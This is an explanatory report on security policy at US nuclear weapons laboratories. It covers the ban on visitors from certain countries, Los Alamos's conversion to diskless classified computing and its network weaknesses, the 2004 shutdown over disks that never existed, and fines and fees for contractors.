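In December 2024 Congress replaced case-by-case checks with a near-total ban on citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Since 15 April 2025 they have not been allowed into non-public areas of the weapons laboratories that directly support the NNSA's work. The ban also covers nuclear weapons plants and sites that support naval reactors. In December 2025 Congress moved the law to a different section of the U.S. Code, titled *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*. Visitors from other sensitive countries still need only an indices check.

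The Energy Secretary can waive the ban for an individual but must notify Congress at least 30 days before the visit. The Secretary has to certify that:

- the visit serves national security;
- the visitor will see no classified information or Restricted Data;
- other agencies have helped to reduce the risks;
- the background check has found no undisclosed links to the military or intelligence services of a banned country.

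The ban exempts American citizens and permanent residents, even if they also hold another passport. It also exempts international nuclear inspectors, participants in certain treaty exchanges, and visitors to parts of a laboratory that do no NNSA work. The Department of Energy's order *DOE O 142.3C*, issued on 31 March 2026, requires officials to apply the ban before they consider any other part of a request.

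A ban by nationality is easier to enforce than a check on each person, and DOE's record with checks is a reason to prefer the simpler rule. But a ban excludes harmless scientists as well as dangerous ones, and it does not address spying by American employees or by people from countries it doesn't cover. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) prefer that AI companies vet people based on individual risk, so that the companies can keep hiring foreign researchers.

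Some members of Congress want to extend the ban to all 17 of DOE's national laboratories, most of which do not design weapons. The U.S. Congress' *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2025) would do this and add Cuba to the list of countries. In June 2026 two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright in support of tighter limits. Chinese nationals made more than 5,000 visits in fiscal 2025, according to DOE data reported by the news agency IANS in *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026). About 1,900 were short-term visits, according to the senators' letter, which Senator Lee's office (2026) published. These totals cover the whole laboratory system, and the ban began halfway through that fiscal year, so they are weak evidence of how well the ban is working at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia.

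## How were removable disks eliminated from classified computing?

DOE used polygraph tests and visitor checks to decide whom to trust, and it removed disks from classified computers to limit what even a trusted person could carry away. Los Alamos had 87,000 registered disks, drives and similar items in 2003 and about 4,300 in March 2008. By then it had nearly finished converting its classified office computers to diskless workstations. The change made it much harder for an insider to copy secrets and walk out with them, but it also put more of those secrets on one central network, where GAO found significant weaknesses in 2009.

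### Tens of thousands of small items

Classified removable media at the laboratories included CDs, Zip disks, removable hard drives and USB drives. Los Alamos had to track the more sensitive "accountable" items individually, each with a barcode, a custodian and regular inventories. That is manageable for a few hundred items, but a system that kept track of 99.99% of 87,000 items would still lose about nine. Nextgov's *Taming the wild west* reports that Linton Brooks, who then ran the NNSA, told Congress in July 2004 that it was hard to control tens of thousands of items one by one.

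Los Alamos repeatedly lost track of classified storage media. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) describes two hard drives of weapon design information that went missing for a time in 2000. They were meant for the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which responds to nuclear and radiological threats. Several times in 2003 and 2004, the laboratory could not account for other media. In July 2004 an inventory failed to find two Zip disks, and staff began searching more than 2,000 safes and vaults, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs Complex-Wide Stand-Down of Classified Operations* (2004). *The Los Alamos Super Vault Type Room* (Kent, 2008), a presentation by a computing specialist at the laboratory, describes one of the decade's incidents only as "lost barcodes", which suggests faulty records rather than theft.

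In October 2006, investigators in a drug case in the town of Los Alamos discovered a more serious breach. A contract worker had copied classified files onto a USB drive and taken it out of the laboratory, along with paper documents.

Better record-keeping can help find a mislaid Zip disk, but it would not have caught the contract worker, or Wen Ho Lee before that. An inventory covers only registered items, and someone who secretly copies data does not register the copy.

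### Rules and engineered controls

GAO distinguished between preventing such losses with administrative controls, which are policies and procedures that staff must follow, and with engineered controls, which are built into the system and prevent staff from doing something forbidden.

In 2004 DOE relied mainly on rules. Los Alamos's director had already halted work there when Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham ordered the whole department to stop using classified removable media from 26 July. Each site had to count every accountable item and repeat the count weekly. It had to keep the items in approved repositories that only trained custodians could open, and lend them out through a formal checkout process. An independent team had to confirm that the new procedures were working before a site could restart, and the Deputy Secretary had to personally approve every restart and exception.

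These rules made it easier to notice a missing disk and work out who had last held it, but they did little to stop an employee with a writable drive from making another disk.

Los Alamos later removed the functions that allowed classified computers to create or copy media, and it began installing new machines that had never had them. GAO also counted random searches and wider drug testing as engineered controls. That stretches the term, because a search may catch or deter someone carrying a disk but does not prevent them from making one.

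### How a diskless workstation works

In the system Kent described, a physicist works at a terminal with a screen, a keyboard and a mouse but no disk, so the terminal loads a minimal operating system over the network. After the physicist logs in with two forms of identification, the terminal opens an encrypted connection across the classified network to a server in a controlled room. The server opens the files, runs the calculation and stores the results. The terminal sends keystrokes and mouse movements to the server and receives only an image of the screen.

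Kent compared this to a glove box, the sealed cabinet in which laboratory workers handle dangerous materials through built-in gloves. Users can create and change classified files but cannot extract them electronically. They can still film the screen, so the aim was to slow theft to the speed of a video camera. This protects large files much better than single facts, because filming a long weapons code page by page would take a long time, but anyone can memorise one measurement, such as the radius of the W88's primary.

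The controlled room was a new type of vault that Los Alamos called the Super Vault-Type Room. An ordinary vault-type room is an alarmed room where a laboratory keeps classified documents, media, weapon parts or network equipment. The scientific divisions at Los Alamos had mostly run their own, but security professionals ran the new one. Kent compared it to a bank that guards the building while customers control their own safe deposit boxes. Nobody could enter alone. Planning began in spring 2007, and a prototype opened that summer.

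Some data still had to leave the system on disks. Douglas listed the main cases in *Classified Medialess Computing in the Applied Physics Division*: sending data to collaborators elsewhere, passing it to parts of the laboratory that were not on the classified network, and moving it to a machine at a different classification level. Disks also arrived from outside, and staff had to load their contents onto the servers. Los Alamos therefore kept the equipment for writing disks but confined it to rooms with controlled access. The new vault also offered classified printing, scanning, faxing and mailing, so fewer people elsewhere needed to handle classified material.

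Paper remained a weak point. The Applied Physics Division had about one networked colour laser printer for every two offices, and Douglas counted these printers among the ways to steal data.

### Choosing the equipment

The Applied Physics Division had about 400 people and worked on the design, performance and safety of nuclear weapons. Its computing staff compared several designs, including these three:

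| Design | In the user's office | Main drawbacks, according to Douglas |
|---|---|---|
| Diskless PC | An ordinary computer without its disk | The user could start it from a CD or attach a new disk |
| Keyboard-and-screen link | A small unit connected by optical fibre to the user's own computer in a vault | About $10,000 per link, plus the computer; maximum distance of 1,000 metres |
| Shared-server terminal | A simple terminal costing about $500 | Poor performance with advanced graphics |

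By 2008 the division already used diskless PCs for classified work, but Douglas considered them too risky because someone could still plug a device into their ports. Technicians had gone from office to office disabling the ports, sometimes with glue. The division decided to spend $2 million on shared-server terminals made by Sun Microsystems.

Los Alamos's own security experts attacked the product before the money was committed. They found a flaw in the server software, which Sun fixed within two weeks. They also found that the setting that stopped terminals from accepting USB storage worked against ordinary users, but a system administrator could easily defeat it, so little more than a rule prevented administrators from using USB storage.

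Douglas feared a malicious administrator more than a malicious user. Administrators can enter the server room, bypass protections and delete the logs that would expose them, and their normal work includes much that would look suspicious if a physicist did it. The division therefore locked the servers in heavy racks inside a vault and let nobody open the racks alone, so that a thief would need an accomplice who also had a Q clearance. It also planned a firewall that would keep USB storage blocked even if an administrator changed the setting, but in 2008 the firewall was still about a year away.

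The weapons engineering staff preferred links that connected a keyboard and screen to a computer in a controlled room. Martinez reported in *Medialess Computing* that 900 of these links served 1,566 users. Each user kept the power of a personal computer, while the computer and its disk stayed in the controlled room.

### The plan that DOE shelved

Computer specialists had proposed diskless workstations long before the Lee case. A Sandia paper from the late 1980s, *A classified LAVC (Local Area VAXcluster) with distributed diskless workstations (CLAVC/DDW)*, suggested using them so that staff could process classified information in their own offices instead of going to a vault. The purpose was to save time rather than to stop insiders. Nextgov reported that the intelligence agencies removed disks from their classified networks in the 1990s, after the CIA officer Aldrich Ames was found to be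 a spy.

In August 2000 the chief information officers of Los Alamos and other DOE sites met at Livermore and agreed on a similar plan. They expected to install "media-less" systems by the end of the year for $10 million to $15 million, and thought these would almost certainly stop a trusted insider from taking secrets. This account comes from a 2001 report by the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, as summarised in Network Computing's *Watchdog* (2004).

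The NNSA did not carry out the plan. Peter Stockton, a special assistant to Energy Secretary Bill Richardson, told Richardson in a 2000 memo that NNSA officials had shelved it because they feared it would hurt morale. According to Stockton, they first offered lockboxes, which gave users more freedom but had security flaws, and then offered an untested version of the diskless technology, putting the scientists' wishes ahead of security.

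Stockton later worked for the Project on Government Oversight, so the memo and the group's report may not be independent evidence. When Network Computing asked the NNSA about the episode in 2004, a spokeswoman said she was not familiar with what had happened under the Clinton administration. But the memo and the report agree on the reason for the decision, and DOE clearly did not have diskless computing in place by the end of 2000.

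The plan was probably too optimistic. Diskless workstations work only in buildings the classified network reaches, and Los Alamos alone later spent $48 million extending its network, according to GAO's *Information Security* (2009). Still, starting in 2000 would have given DOE a head start of nearly four years.

### The five-year plan

Abraham revived the idea on 7 May 2004, with the goal of letting weapons designers do their desktop work without disks within five years. On 15 July, after Los Alamos reported the missing Zip disks, he told his deputy, Kyle McSlarrow, to look into moving faster, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs McSlarrow to Take Personal Charge of Security Inquiry* (2004).

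Outside experts disagreed about how long eliminating the disks should take. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who follows government secrecy, told Nextgov that it was "not a five-year job". David Daoud, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, thought it might take ten. DOE and the NNSA eventually set a deadline of 30 September 2008, a little over four years and four months after Abraham's announcement.

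Charlotte Lindsey, who led the conversion at Los Alamos, said that "no additional funding was initially identified" for it, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Diskless Conversion Project helping Lab manage information security risk* (2008). But the project could use the new vault and the larger classified network, and Congress had provided $40 million for the network in fiscal 2005 and 2006. Security officers in each part of the laboratory converted the machines while also carrying out a separate security order that the Energy Secretary had issued in 2007.

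Some groups asked to keep a computer with a disk, and they had to justify the exemption. The laboratory considered whether it could eliminate the workstation, whether staff could do the job elsewhere, whether the need was worth the expense, and whether the exemption had to be permanent.

### Did Los Alamos meet the deadline?

The effort to eliminate removable disks from classified computing probably came close to succeeding, but the public evidence does not settle whether it did. In March 2008 Lindsey said the laboratory had beaten its target for the previous fiscal year and was on course to finish by 30 September. Douglas wrote that DOE no longer allowed classified desktop computers with disks.

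Martinez reported that every classified desktop computer in weapons engineering was diskless and that only machine controllers, the computers that operate equipment, still had disks. His slides have a 2008 release number but describe a processor that Intel did not sell until 2010. His report may therefore date from after the deadline, and it covers only one part of the laboratory.

Los Alamos cut its accountable media in active use by 95%, from a peak of 87,000 in 2003 to about 4,300 in March 2008. By July 2004 the laboratory had already removed 50,000 items, or 60% of what it had held the previous December, in a separate clean-up that began before Abraham announced his plan. Most of the reduction therefore came from getting rid of disks the laboratory could do without, rather than from the later conversion to diskless workstations. The conversion was still necessary, because without it staff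 could have gone on making new disks.

The figure of 4,300 also leaves out some disks. Los Alamos estimated that it had another 6,500 pieces of classified removable media that did not need individual tracking, and it had put others into permanent archives. Officials can also lower the accountable total by changing the rules. Lobsenz reported that the NNSA later dropped some controls on disks holding certain classified data because it considered those controls unnecessary.

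The number of vault-type rooms fell much less, from 142 to 111, with plans to reach 106. Vaults that also held documents or weapon parts were needed even after their disks were removed, and Los Alamos still had about nine million classified documents that it did not track individually. The new vault held about 65% of the accountable media according to GAO, or 75% according to Kent. But in May 2008 it provided diskless computing to only about 150 people, so nearly all users of the classified network must have relied on servers elsewhere. The laboratory was planning a full-size version.

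### Y-12, Sandia and Livermore

By August 2004, staff at the Y-12 weapons plant were already using software that let ordinary PCs run without their own disks, at a cost of $200 to $600 per workstation. The plant had developed the software with VenturCom, and it met the NNSA's security requirements, according to a SpaceDaily article that reads like the company's publicity. The approach was cheap and quick because it kept the existing PCs, but it left a full computer in each office, which is why Douglas rejected diskless PCs at Los Alamos four years later.

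Sandia had been working on the technology for even longer. *Trusted Gate Closes on Thin-Client Computer Network Security Holes* (Hankins, 1999) described its researchers' efforts to secure networks in which central servers do most of the computing for simple terminals. Yet Sandia still used removable disks in July 2004, when it could not find a floppy disk that officials did not believe held weapons data. Sandia National Laboratories listed a "Classified Diskless Initiative Endgame" among its computing highlights for 2008, so it seems to have finished, or nearly finished, at about the same time as Los Alamos.

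Livermore's progress is the hardest to judge. In March and April 2008, six months before the deadline, DOE inspectors found that it lacked some of the physical and administrative controls needed to protect all its classified material. NNSA's *FY2008 LLNL PER*, the agency's yearly evaluation of the laboratory, reports 54 findings from that inspection. The findings ranged from guards to computers, so they provide little evidence about disks.

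Staff from Livermore, Sandia and several weapons plants visited Los Alamos to see its weapons engineering system. Los Alamos had the worst record of losing disks, but it had become an example for the other sites, though its new network also had problems.

### The risks that moved to the network

Los Alamos officials told GAO in 2008 that moving information from disks to the network replaced a physical security risk with a computer security risk. They said they could limit the new risk by protecting the network and controlling access.

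GAO tested that claim between November 2008 and July 2009, just after the diskless deadline. The classified network then connected more than 3,900 computers and other devices and served about 3,800 users. The auditors examined five systems that were critical to the laboratory's weapons work, and found these faults:

- Users could reach more classified information than their jobs required.
- The laboratory did not always manage passwords securely, so an insider might guess a colleague's password.
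- Encryption did not always meet the NNSA's rules.
- Logs recorded logins but missed some other activity.
- Staff had not fixed some known kinds of software flaw, and GAO's own tests found weaknesses that the laboratory's tests had missed.

The laboratory also did not mark the classification of individual files on the network or keep an inventory of them. It had barcoded and counted its disks for years, but after moving their contents to the network, it did not know how many classified documents the network held or of what kind. GAO warned that this would make it harder to detect misuse or investigate a breach.

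System administrators received too little attention, even though Douglas had identified them as the greatest danger. GAO checked the training records of 176 people with special privileges or security duties on the five systems. All had taken the annual course that every user of classified computers takes, but the laboratory did not require specialised training for system administrators.

Part of the problem was that each division secured its own networked computers in its own way, and the central computer security office could not force divisions to follow the laboratory's policies. One division might promptly fix a software flaw that another left unfixed on the same network.

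From fiscal 2005 to 2008 the laboratory also spent about $48 million on extending the network but only about $17 million on its basic security programme, which had received more in earlier years. GAO's figures are in millions of 2009 dollars:

| Fiscal year | Network expansion | Core security programme |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 0 | 10.3 |
| 2003 | 0 | 9.0 |
| 2004 | 0 | 5.1 |
| 2005 | 21.6 | 4.9 |
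| 2006 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| 2007 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| 2008 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

Spending on core security was less than half its 2002 level during the years when Los Alamos was moving more and more secrets onto the network. The figures understate the total because they omit some management costs that the laboratory could not divide between its classified and unclassified networks. In September 2006 the directors of all three weapons laboratories warned the NNSA that proposed cuts to computer security would create an unacceptable risk. For fiscal 2008 Los Alamos asked for $27 million to protect its classified and unclassified networks and received $18 million. The NNSA said it had divided the available money according to risk.

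GAO put its specific examples in a classified report, so outsiders cannot tell how easily someone could have exploited the faults, but it said a knowledgeable insider could do so. Such a person might have been able to see more secrets in 2009 than an insider using Zip disks could have seen in 2003, but would have found it much harder to take them away in bulk. The NNSA generally agreed with the report and said Los Alamos had already completed most of the corrective work. GAO had not tested those corrections, and the laboratory still had no plans to fix 104 weaknesses that its own tests had found in the five systems.

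## Why did scientists resist the new rules, and when were they right?

Scientists at the weapons laboratories objected to many of the security rules that followed the Wen Ho Lee case. The evidence supports their claims that treating open research like weapons work protected little and that harsh punishment gave people a reason to hide mistakes. Their case was weaker when they doubted that secrets were at risk. The dispute peaked in July 2004, when the director of Los Alamos stopped nearly all work there, partly because of two supposedly missing disks that turned out never to have existed.

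### What the Rudman panel found

In 1999 many officials told the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the laboratories' scientific culture got in the way of security, though they disagreed about what that culture was. They most often mentioned the scientists' arrogance, which did not surprise the panel. Weapons physicists work in a field that few administrators understand, and the leaders above them keep changing. An administrator who only vaguely understands a project cannot tell which rules would hamper it unreasonably, so the physicists have little reason to trust the administrator's judgment.

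Culture is hard to test for because nobody can define it. Much of the resistance the panel documented came from managers rather than researchers. Officials had waited out reformers or done the minimum, as when a laboratory checked outgoing emails but not their attachments. Officials told the panel that middle managers were carrying on with "business as usual" even after months of scandal.

Laboratory officials also disputed the risk. At one site they initially refused to fix a weakness that could expose sensitive information, because a loss was only alleged to be possible and "no probability is assigned" to it. They had reason to ask how likely a loss was, since no laboratory can fix every conceivable weakness. But nobody could have given them a reliable number, because successful thefts often go unnoticed and the laboratories' records were too poor to show how much had gone missing.

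Other objections concerned equipment that did not suit the work. NNSA officials reportedly shelved diskless computing in 2000 because they feared it would hurt morale, which was a poor reason to leave secrets on disks. The Nuclear Emergency Search Team had a better case for portable storage, because its members had to be ready to fly anywhere at any time to disable a nuclear device and needed to carry weapon data with them. After two of the team's hard drives went missing in 2000, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson asked former senator Howard Baker and former representative Lee Hamilton to review the incident. *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000) recommended stronger security but also told DOE to consult the team's members about the procedures they would have to follow.

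### The scientists' own reasons

The scientists' most general argument was that good research depends on exchange with outsiders, and the Rudman panel largely agreed. By 1995 foreign citizens were earning 40% of American doctorates in science and engineering, so a laboratory that avoided them would lose much of the available talent. Three Chinese citizens and a Hungarian at Oak Ridge, another DOE laboratory, had recently won a leading prize in supercomputing. At Livermore, a Bulgarian and a Canadian were helping to solve problems in fluid dynamics. The panel wanted DOE to screen visitors properly but keep inviting them.

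Scientists also complained that some rules burdened them without protecting anything important. John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense who led a commission on the subject for DOE, wrote in *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that many of the measures DOE took after the Lee case and the loss of the hard drives were "simply misguided or misapplied". DOE had imposed them across the department, including on laboratories that did little or no secret work.

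One example was the label "sensitive unclassified information", which DOE applied to material that was not secret but that officials thought needed care. Anne Witkowsky, director of the Commission on Science and Security, called the category confusing. She said in *A Report of The Commission on Science and Security* that its loose use hindered scientists and made it harder for security staff to control the information that did need protection.

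Scientists said DOE's "zero tolerance" policy on security breaches discouraged people from reporting them. The emergency team's hard drives at Los Alamos had been missing for at least 24 days when the laboratory's director learned of it on 1 June 2000. Baker and Hamilton recommended ending zero tolerance so that employees could report incidents without fear of undue reprisals. One scientist quoted in their report suggested an amnesty with a modest penalty "if you want the truth about the hard drives", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat* (2000).

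Nobody has shown that fear caused the delay. Baker and Hamilton did not interview the people under suspicion, to avoid interfering with the criminal investigation. But DOE's inspector general concluded in May 2000 that pressure from managers might have made Los Alamos's assessments of its own security inaccurate, according to Associated Press' *Los Alamos Security Reports in Question* (2000).

### The disks that never existed

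On 7 July 2004 staff at Los Alamos reported two classified disks missing. A week later a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing the required eye protection. Laboratory officials said employees in both cases had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what happened. G. Peter Nanos, the director since January 2003, halted work with classified removable media on 15 July and nearly all other work the next day, according to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005).

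Nanos told the staff that anyone who thought the rules were silly should resign. "If I have to restart the Laboratory with 10 people, I will," he said. DOE was about to open the contract to run the laboratory to competition for the first time in 61 years. Nanos warned that the University of California would lose the contract if "one of the cowboys" did something stupid, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004). The laboratory suspended 23 employees, 19 of them over the disks. By November it had fired four people and punished eight others for the two incidents.

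In mid-August a New Mexico television station reported that the disks had never existed. DOE investigators confirmed this in a review released the following January, and the FBI reached the same conclusion, according to Associated Press' *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005). Staff had entered barcodes in the inventory for two disks that were never made. The employees responsible later falsified the records to hide the error.

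The laboratory had therefore lost no secrets, but the falsification was serious because the laboratory relied mainly on the inventory to notice missing disks. The case also lends some support to the scientists' argument about punishment, since fear would explain, though not excuse, covering up a harmless clerical mistake. A similar error in March 2004 had caused much less trouble. Someone had destroyed a classified disk without the proper paperwork, and staff reported the problem to the responsible officials.

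### How long did the shutdown last?

Brad Lee Holian, a theoretical physicist who had worked at Los Alamos for 32 years, wrote that the shutdown cost more than two months of work. GAO found that it disrupted some areas for as long as ten months. Both are right, because the laboratory restarted in stages. Managers and local NNSA officials divided its work into 384 activities by level of risk:

| Risk | Examples | Activities | Cleared to resume normal work | Days after 16 July 2004 |
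|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Administration, unclassified computing | 341 | All by 18 August 2004 | 33 |
| Moderate | Light laboratory work, routine industrial tasks | 25 | All by 16 December 2004 | 153 |
| High | Nuclear materials, classified removable media | 18 | 78% by 3 February 2005, all by 27 May 2005 | 202 and 315 |

Scientists had no classified computing until mid-September, so "two months" fairly describes the shutdown as many theorists would have experienced it. Holian was also writing in 2004, before the most hazardous work had fully restarted. The NNSA let some urgent activities continue throughout the shutdown under special oversight. An employee stayed in Greece, for example, to calibrate radiation detectors for the Athens Olympics. A few of the most dangerous of these activities, such as explosive tests for weapons programmes, remained under that oversight until May 2005.

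Before moderate- and high-risk work could restart, staff had to assess their own activities, and a board of senior managers and NNSA officials checked the results. The reviews identified 430 safety and security problems that staff had to fix before restarting and another 3,047 that they could fix later. The laboratory clearly had many problems, but these figures do not show that everyone had to stop work to find them.

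### What it cost

Los Alamos estimated that the shutdown cost $121 million, while the NNSA estimated up to $370 million. GAO found neither figure accurate because the laboratory had not recorded how much time employees spent on the shutdown.

The Los Alamos and NNSA estimates differed mainly because the two counted the cost of a partly reopened unit differently. GAO gave the example of a unit that spends $10,000 a day on labour, with 40% going to low-risk work, 50% to moderate-risk work and 10% to high-risk work. Los Alamos counted a cost of $6,000 a day once the low-risk work restarted, and $1,000 a day once the moderate-risk work had restarted too. The NNSA counted the full $10,000 a day until all the work had restarted. It knew this was too high and presented its figure only as an upper limit.

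The laboratory's figure was too low because it left out support staff who had returned to work but were serving programmes that were still shut. Including them would have raised the total to about $155 million. The figure also relied on managers' estimates of how their staff divided their time. In December 2004 the NNSA asked employees to correct their time records back to October, but dropped the request after Los Alamos replied that this would take more than 16,000 hours and cost $1.6 million. Neither estimate specifically covered the cost of fixing the 3,047 less urgent problems or of later delays to research.

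Most of the money went on salaries that the government would have paid anyway, so a laboratory spokesman could say that the exercise "didn't cost anything above normal operating costs", as Physics Today's *LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low* (2004) reported. But those salaries paid for inventories, training and safety reviews instead of research. The two estimates are about 6% and 18% of the laboratory's yearly operating costs of roughly $2 billion.

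The rest of DOE halted only its work with the more sensitive classified removable media, and almost all sites resumed within six weeks. The sites reported combined costs of $13.2 million, including $4.7 million at Livermore and $2.6 million at Sandia. They calculated these costs differently, so the total is rough, and none was dealing with the laser accident or the other safety problems at Los Alamos. Even so, the difference suggests that a halt limited to disks would have been far cheaper. The head of the NNSA's Los Alamos office had discussed a series of smaller safety shutdowns with the laboratory's managers, but they had not agreed on a plan by July. He later told GAO that the full shutdown had been appropriate.

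GAO considered it reasonable for the NNSA to reimburse nearly all the university's costs, although the NNSA was still disputing $14.3 million in late 2005. The NNSA also cut the university's fee. In March 2006, according to GAO, it told its main contractors to record the costs of any future shutdown separately.

### What happened to the research

The weapons programmes suffered most because they relied on the hazardous facilities that reopened last. Programme managers told GAO that almost all the programmes had recovered by the end of September 2005 and that only one major delivery date had changed. The programmes caught up partly by cancelling less important tests and giving scientists less time to analyse results. An unexpected result would therefore have been harder to deal with, although the tests completed by late 2005 had matched predictions.

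Some delays were still substantial:

- The final design review for refurbishing the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, took place three months late.
- Los Alamos expected to open the second half of a facility that takes X-ray images of mock weapons as they implode six months late, in March 2008.
- Sandia could not build 300 neutron generators, a component that every nuclear weapon needs and that wears out, because Los Alamos could not supply a part.
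- A project to dispose of surplus weapons material lost $14 million, by the NNSA's estimate, and the start of a demonstration slipped by as much as 18 months.
- Los Alamos cancelled a course for international nuclear inspectors, and some of them went into the field without the training.

The ban on using disks delayed a safety programme. Pantex, which assembles and dismantles warheads, was studying how accidents might happen there and sent its scenarios to Los Alamos for analysis on classified disks. The shutdown delayed the finished analyses by about three months for one weapon and six for another.

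There were some benefits. Scientists who could not run experiments wrote papers and worked through a backlog of less hazardous projects, and one group finished an important review of its software. Robert Reinovsky, a programme manager, described the extra training as "a slightly bitter pill" but said people were glad they could give their views.

### Testing Holian's comparison

*Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?* (Holian, 2004) examined whether the laboratory was unusually careless about safety. It compared injuries and work-related illnesses per 100 person-years from 1993 to 2003 at seven DOE laboratories with those at the chemical company DuPont and the chemical and manufacturing industry averages. Holian found that from 2000 onward, Los Alamos had the best record among comparable DOE laboratories and a better one than DuPont, a leader in industrial safety. He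 added that its record on serious accidents and near misses was no worse than that of other laboratories.

Comparing Los Alamos with other laboratories is more useful than comparing it with industry, because its mix of jobs is closer to that of Livermore and Sandia than to that of a chemical company. Los Alamos handles plutonium and high explosives, but 89% of the activities on the shutdown list were low-risk, and many of its employees work at desks. A better record at Los Alamos than at Livermore and Sandia is evidence against the claim that Los Alamos was uniquely reckless.

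The laboratory reported 98 safety, security and environmental incidents in the year to June 2004, shortly before the shutdown, up from 81 in fiscal 2002. These are totals rather than rates, and they include events such as a sewage spill that injured nobody, so they do not contradict Holian's figures. They do support Nanos's concern about a worsening trend, as does a list of incidents that included two electrical accidents that nearly killed workers.

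A low injury rate can also mean that people are not reporting injuries. In June 2005 a Los Alamos employee inhaled acid fumes and went to the hospital but did not tell managers for seven weeks. One case cannot show how common such delays were, and employees at other laboratories may also have failed to report injuries.

The main limitation of Holian's analysis is that it measured injuries, whereas Nanos was also worried about secrets. Holian acknowledged that there was only anecdotal evidence on whether staff followed security rules, but suggested that people who worked safely probably handled secrets carefully too. That does not follow, because a chemist who takes shortcuts with acid may get burned but may never suffer any consequences for leaving a disk in the wrong safe. Holian's more relevant point is that Sandia and a DOE office in Albuquerque had also lost track of classified media.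 This suggests that the problem was not unique to Los Alamos, though it does not show that Los Alamos was careful.

Officials had their own evidence of a bad attitude among staff. They told GAO that employees knew the rules but had long considered many safety precautions unnecessary and too cumbersome. A 2001 report to the laboratory's management had also found that staff saw excessive safety, security and environmental requirements as an obstacle to their science. The head of the NNSA's local office thought the laboratory was ten years behind other DOE sites in safe working practices. But these are opinions, and staff may have been right that some rules were excessive.

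### Morale and departures

The shutdown damaged morale. Some employees put stickers on their cars that read "Striving for a Work-free Safe Zone", according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Nuclear Lab's 'Cowboy Culture'* (2004). Rhon Keinigs, a weapons scientist with 21 years in his division, objected to Nanos's suggestion that the whole laboratory had a bad culture, and described a deepening divide within it. Employees distrusted managers so much that rumours spread when many did not receive the December 2004 issue of Physics Today, which contained Holian's article.

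There is less evidence that scientists left. Holian and others predicted early retirements and difficulty recruiting, but gave no figures. In 2000 the main computer science group at Los Alamos lost many people, and more candidates were turning down jobs, but private companies were offering better pay. The shutdown may have made such losses worse, though it is impossible to say by how much.

### The Hamre commission's alternative

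Richardson had set up the Commission on Science and Security in October 2000, and it delivered its report to his successor, Spencer Abraham, in May 2002. Its 19 members came from science, defence, intelligence, law enforcement and universities. They met no scientist who thought protecting secrets was unimportant, and no security official who thought scientists should avoid outside colleagues. But the two groups disagreed about which risks mattered and how to reduce them, and they had stopped trusting each other. Security staff thought scientists did not appreciate the threat and so needed detailed rules, while scientists thought the rules mainly helped security staff demonstrate compliance.

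The commission proposed "risk-based security", which means giving the most protection to whatever would do the most harm if lost. Hamre compared DOE's secret work to a few islands in an ocean of open science, and argued that if the department tried to guard the whole ocean, it would guard the islands badly. Each laboratory would assess its risks every year and decide where extra spending would do the most good, taking into account how much research would be lost because of a rule. DOE would set priorities and check results but leave the laboratories more freedom in how to achieve them.

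The commission wanted scientists to help write the rules. It proposed a council under the deputy secretary, with members from the laboratories, security and counterintelligence, to develop policy for the department, and a similar group at each laboratory. It also wanted DOE to redefine zero tolerance so that managers could use their judgment, and to stop using the "sensitive unclassified" labels.

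This approach depends on knowing where the secrets are, and in 2009 Los Alamos still had no inventory of the classified files on its network. The approach also requires trust in the laboratories, which their record did not always justify. The commission wanted to let laboratory directors decide how much advance screening some foreign visitors needed, although GAO had advised against a similar plan in 1998.

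The commission's most questionable advice was to reject a separate security budget outside the laboratory director's control. It called the idea "a flawed concept", arguing that the person responsible for the work should also control the resources it needs. Watkins's task force and Richardson had both wanted a separate budget, and the later fall in spending on core computer security at Los Alamos favours their view.

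By mid-July 2002 DOE had reported that it had "begun to implement" 39 of the commission's 45 recommendations, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Recommendations For Improving Security at DOE Labs* (2002). That was DOE's own count, and it does not show how many reforms were finished. Witkowsky thought it was too early to measure any results. DOE later ended routine polygraph screening, and Congress put counterintelligence under a single office. Both were the commission's ideas, but other reviewers had also criticised the old arrangements.

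The 2004 Los Alamos shutdown shows how little the commission had changed the response to a security scare. The commission had wanted each laboratory director to be both chief scientist and chief security officer, and Nanos used that kind of authority to stop 341 low-risk activities along with the dangerous ones. The laboratory followed the order of risk only when it restarted work. But during the shutdown, staff also destroyed about 15,000 classified disks and other items and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 libraries run by security specialists. This was much closer to what Hamre had meant by protecting the islands.

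## Did fines, fees and competition make contractors take security seriously?

When a contractor handled secrets badly, the US government could cut its fee, fine it, order it to fix specific problems or hire another contractor to run the laboratory. Between 2003 and 2018 it did all of these at Los Alamos. The contractors responded, but often by completing tasks that were poor evidence of whether secrets were safer. The largest penalty of the period, about $57 million, followed a nuclear waste accident.

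### What the government could do

Until 2006, the University of California could earn a fee of up to $8.7 million a year at Los Alamos on top of its costs. Of this, $3.5 million was fixed and up to $5.2 million depended on performance. The maximum fee was about 0.4% of the laboratory's annual operating costs, and the university probably valued the prestige of the work more than the money.

In October 1999, Congress allowed DOE to fine contractors up to $100,000 for each violation of the rules on classified information. DOE took more than five years to start using this power. It proposed a rule in April 2002, and every comment it received came from representatives of its contractors. Some feared being fined for accidentally misclassifying a single document. According to the Department of Energy's *Procedural Rules for the Assessment of Civil Penalties for Classified Information Security* (2005),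 the final rule took effect on 25 February 2005. It ranked violations by severity and let DOE waive the fine when a contractor found, reported and promptly fixed its own mistake. Contractors that failed to disclose violations they should have known about could face a separate fine for each day. The limit has since risen to $187,668 per violation, according to the eCFR.

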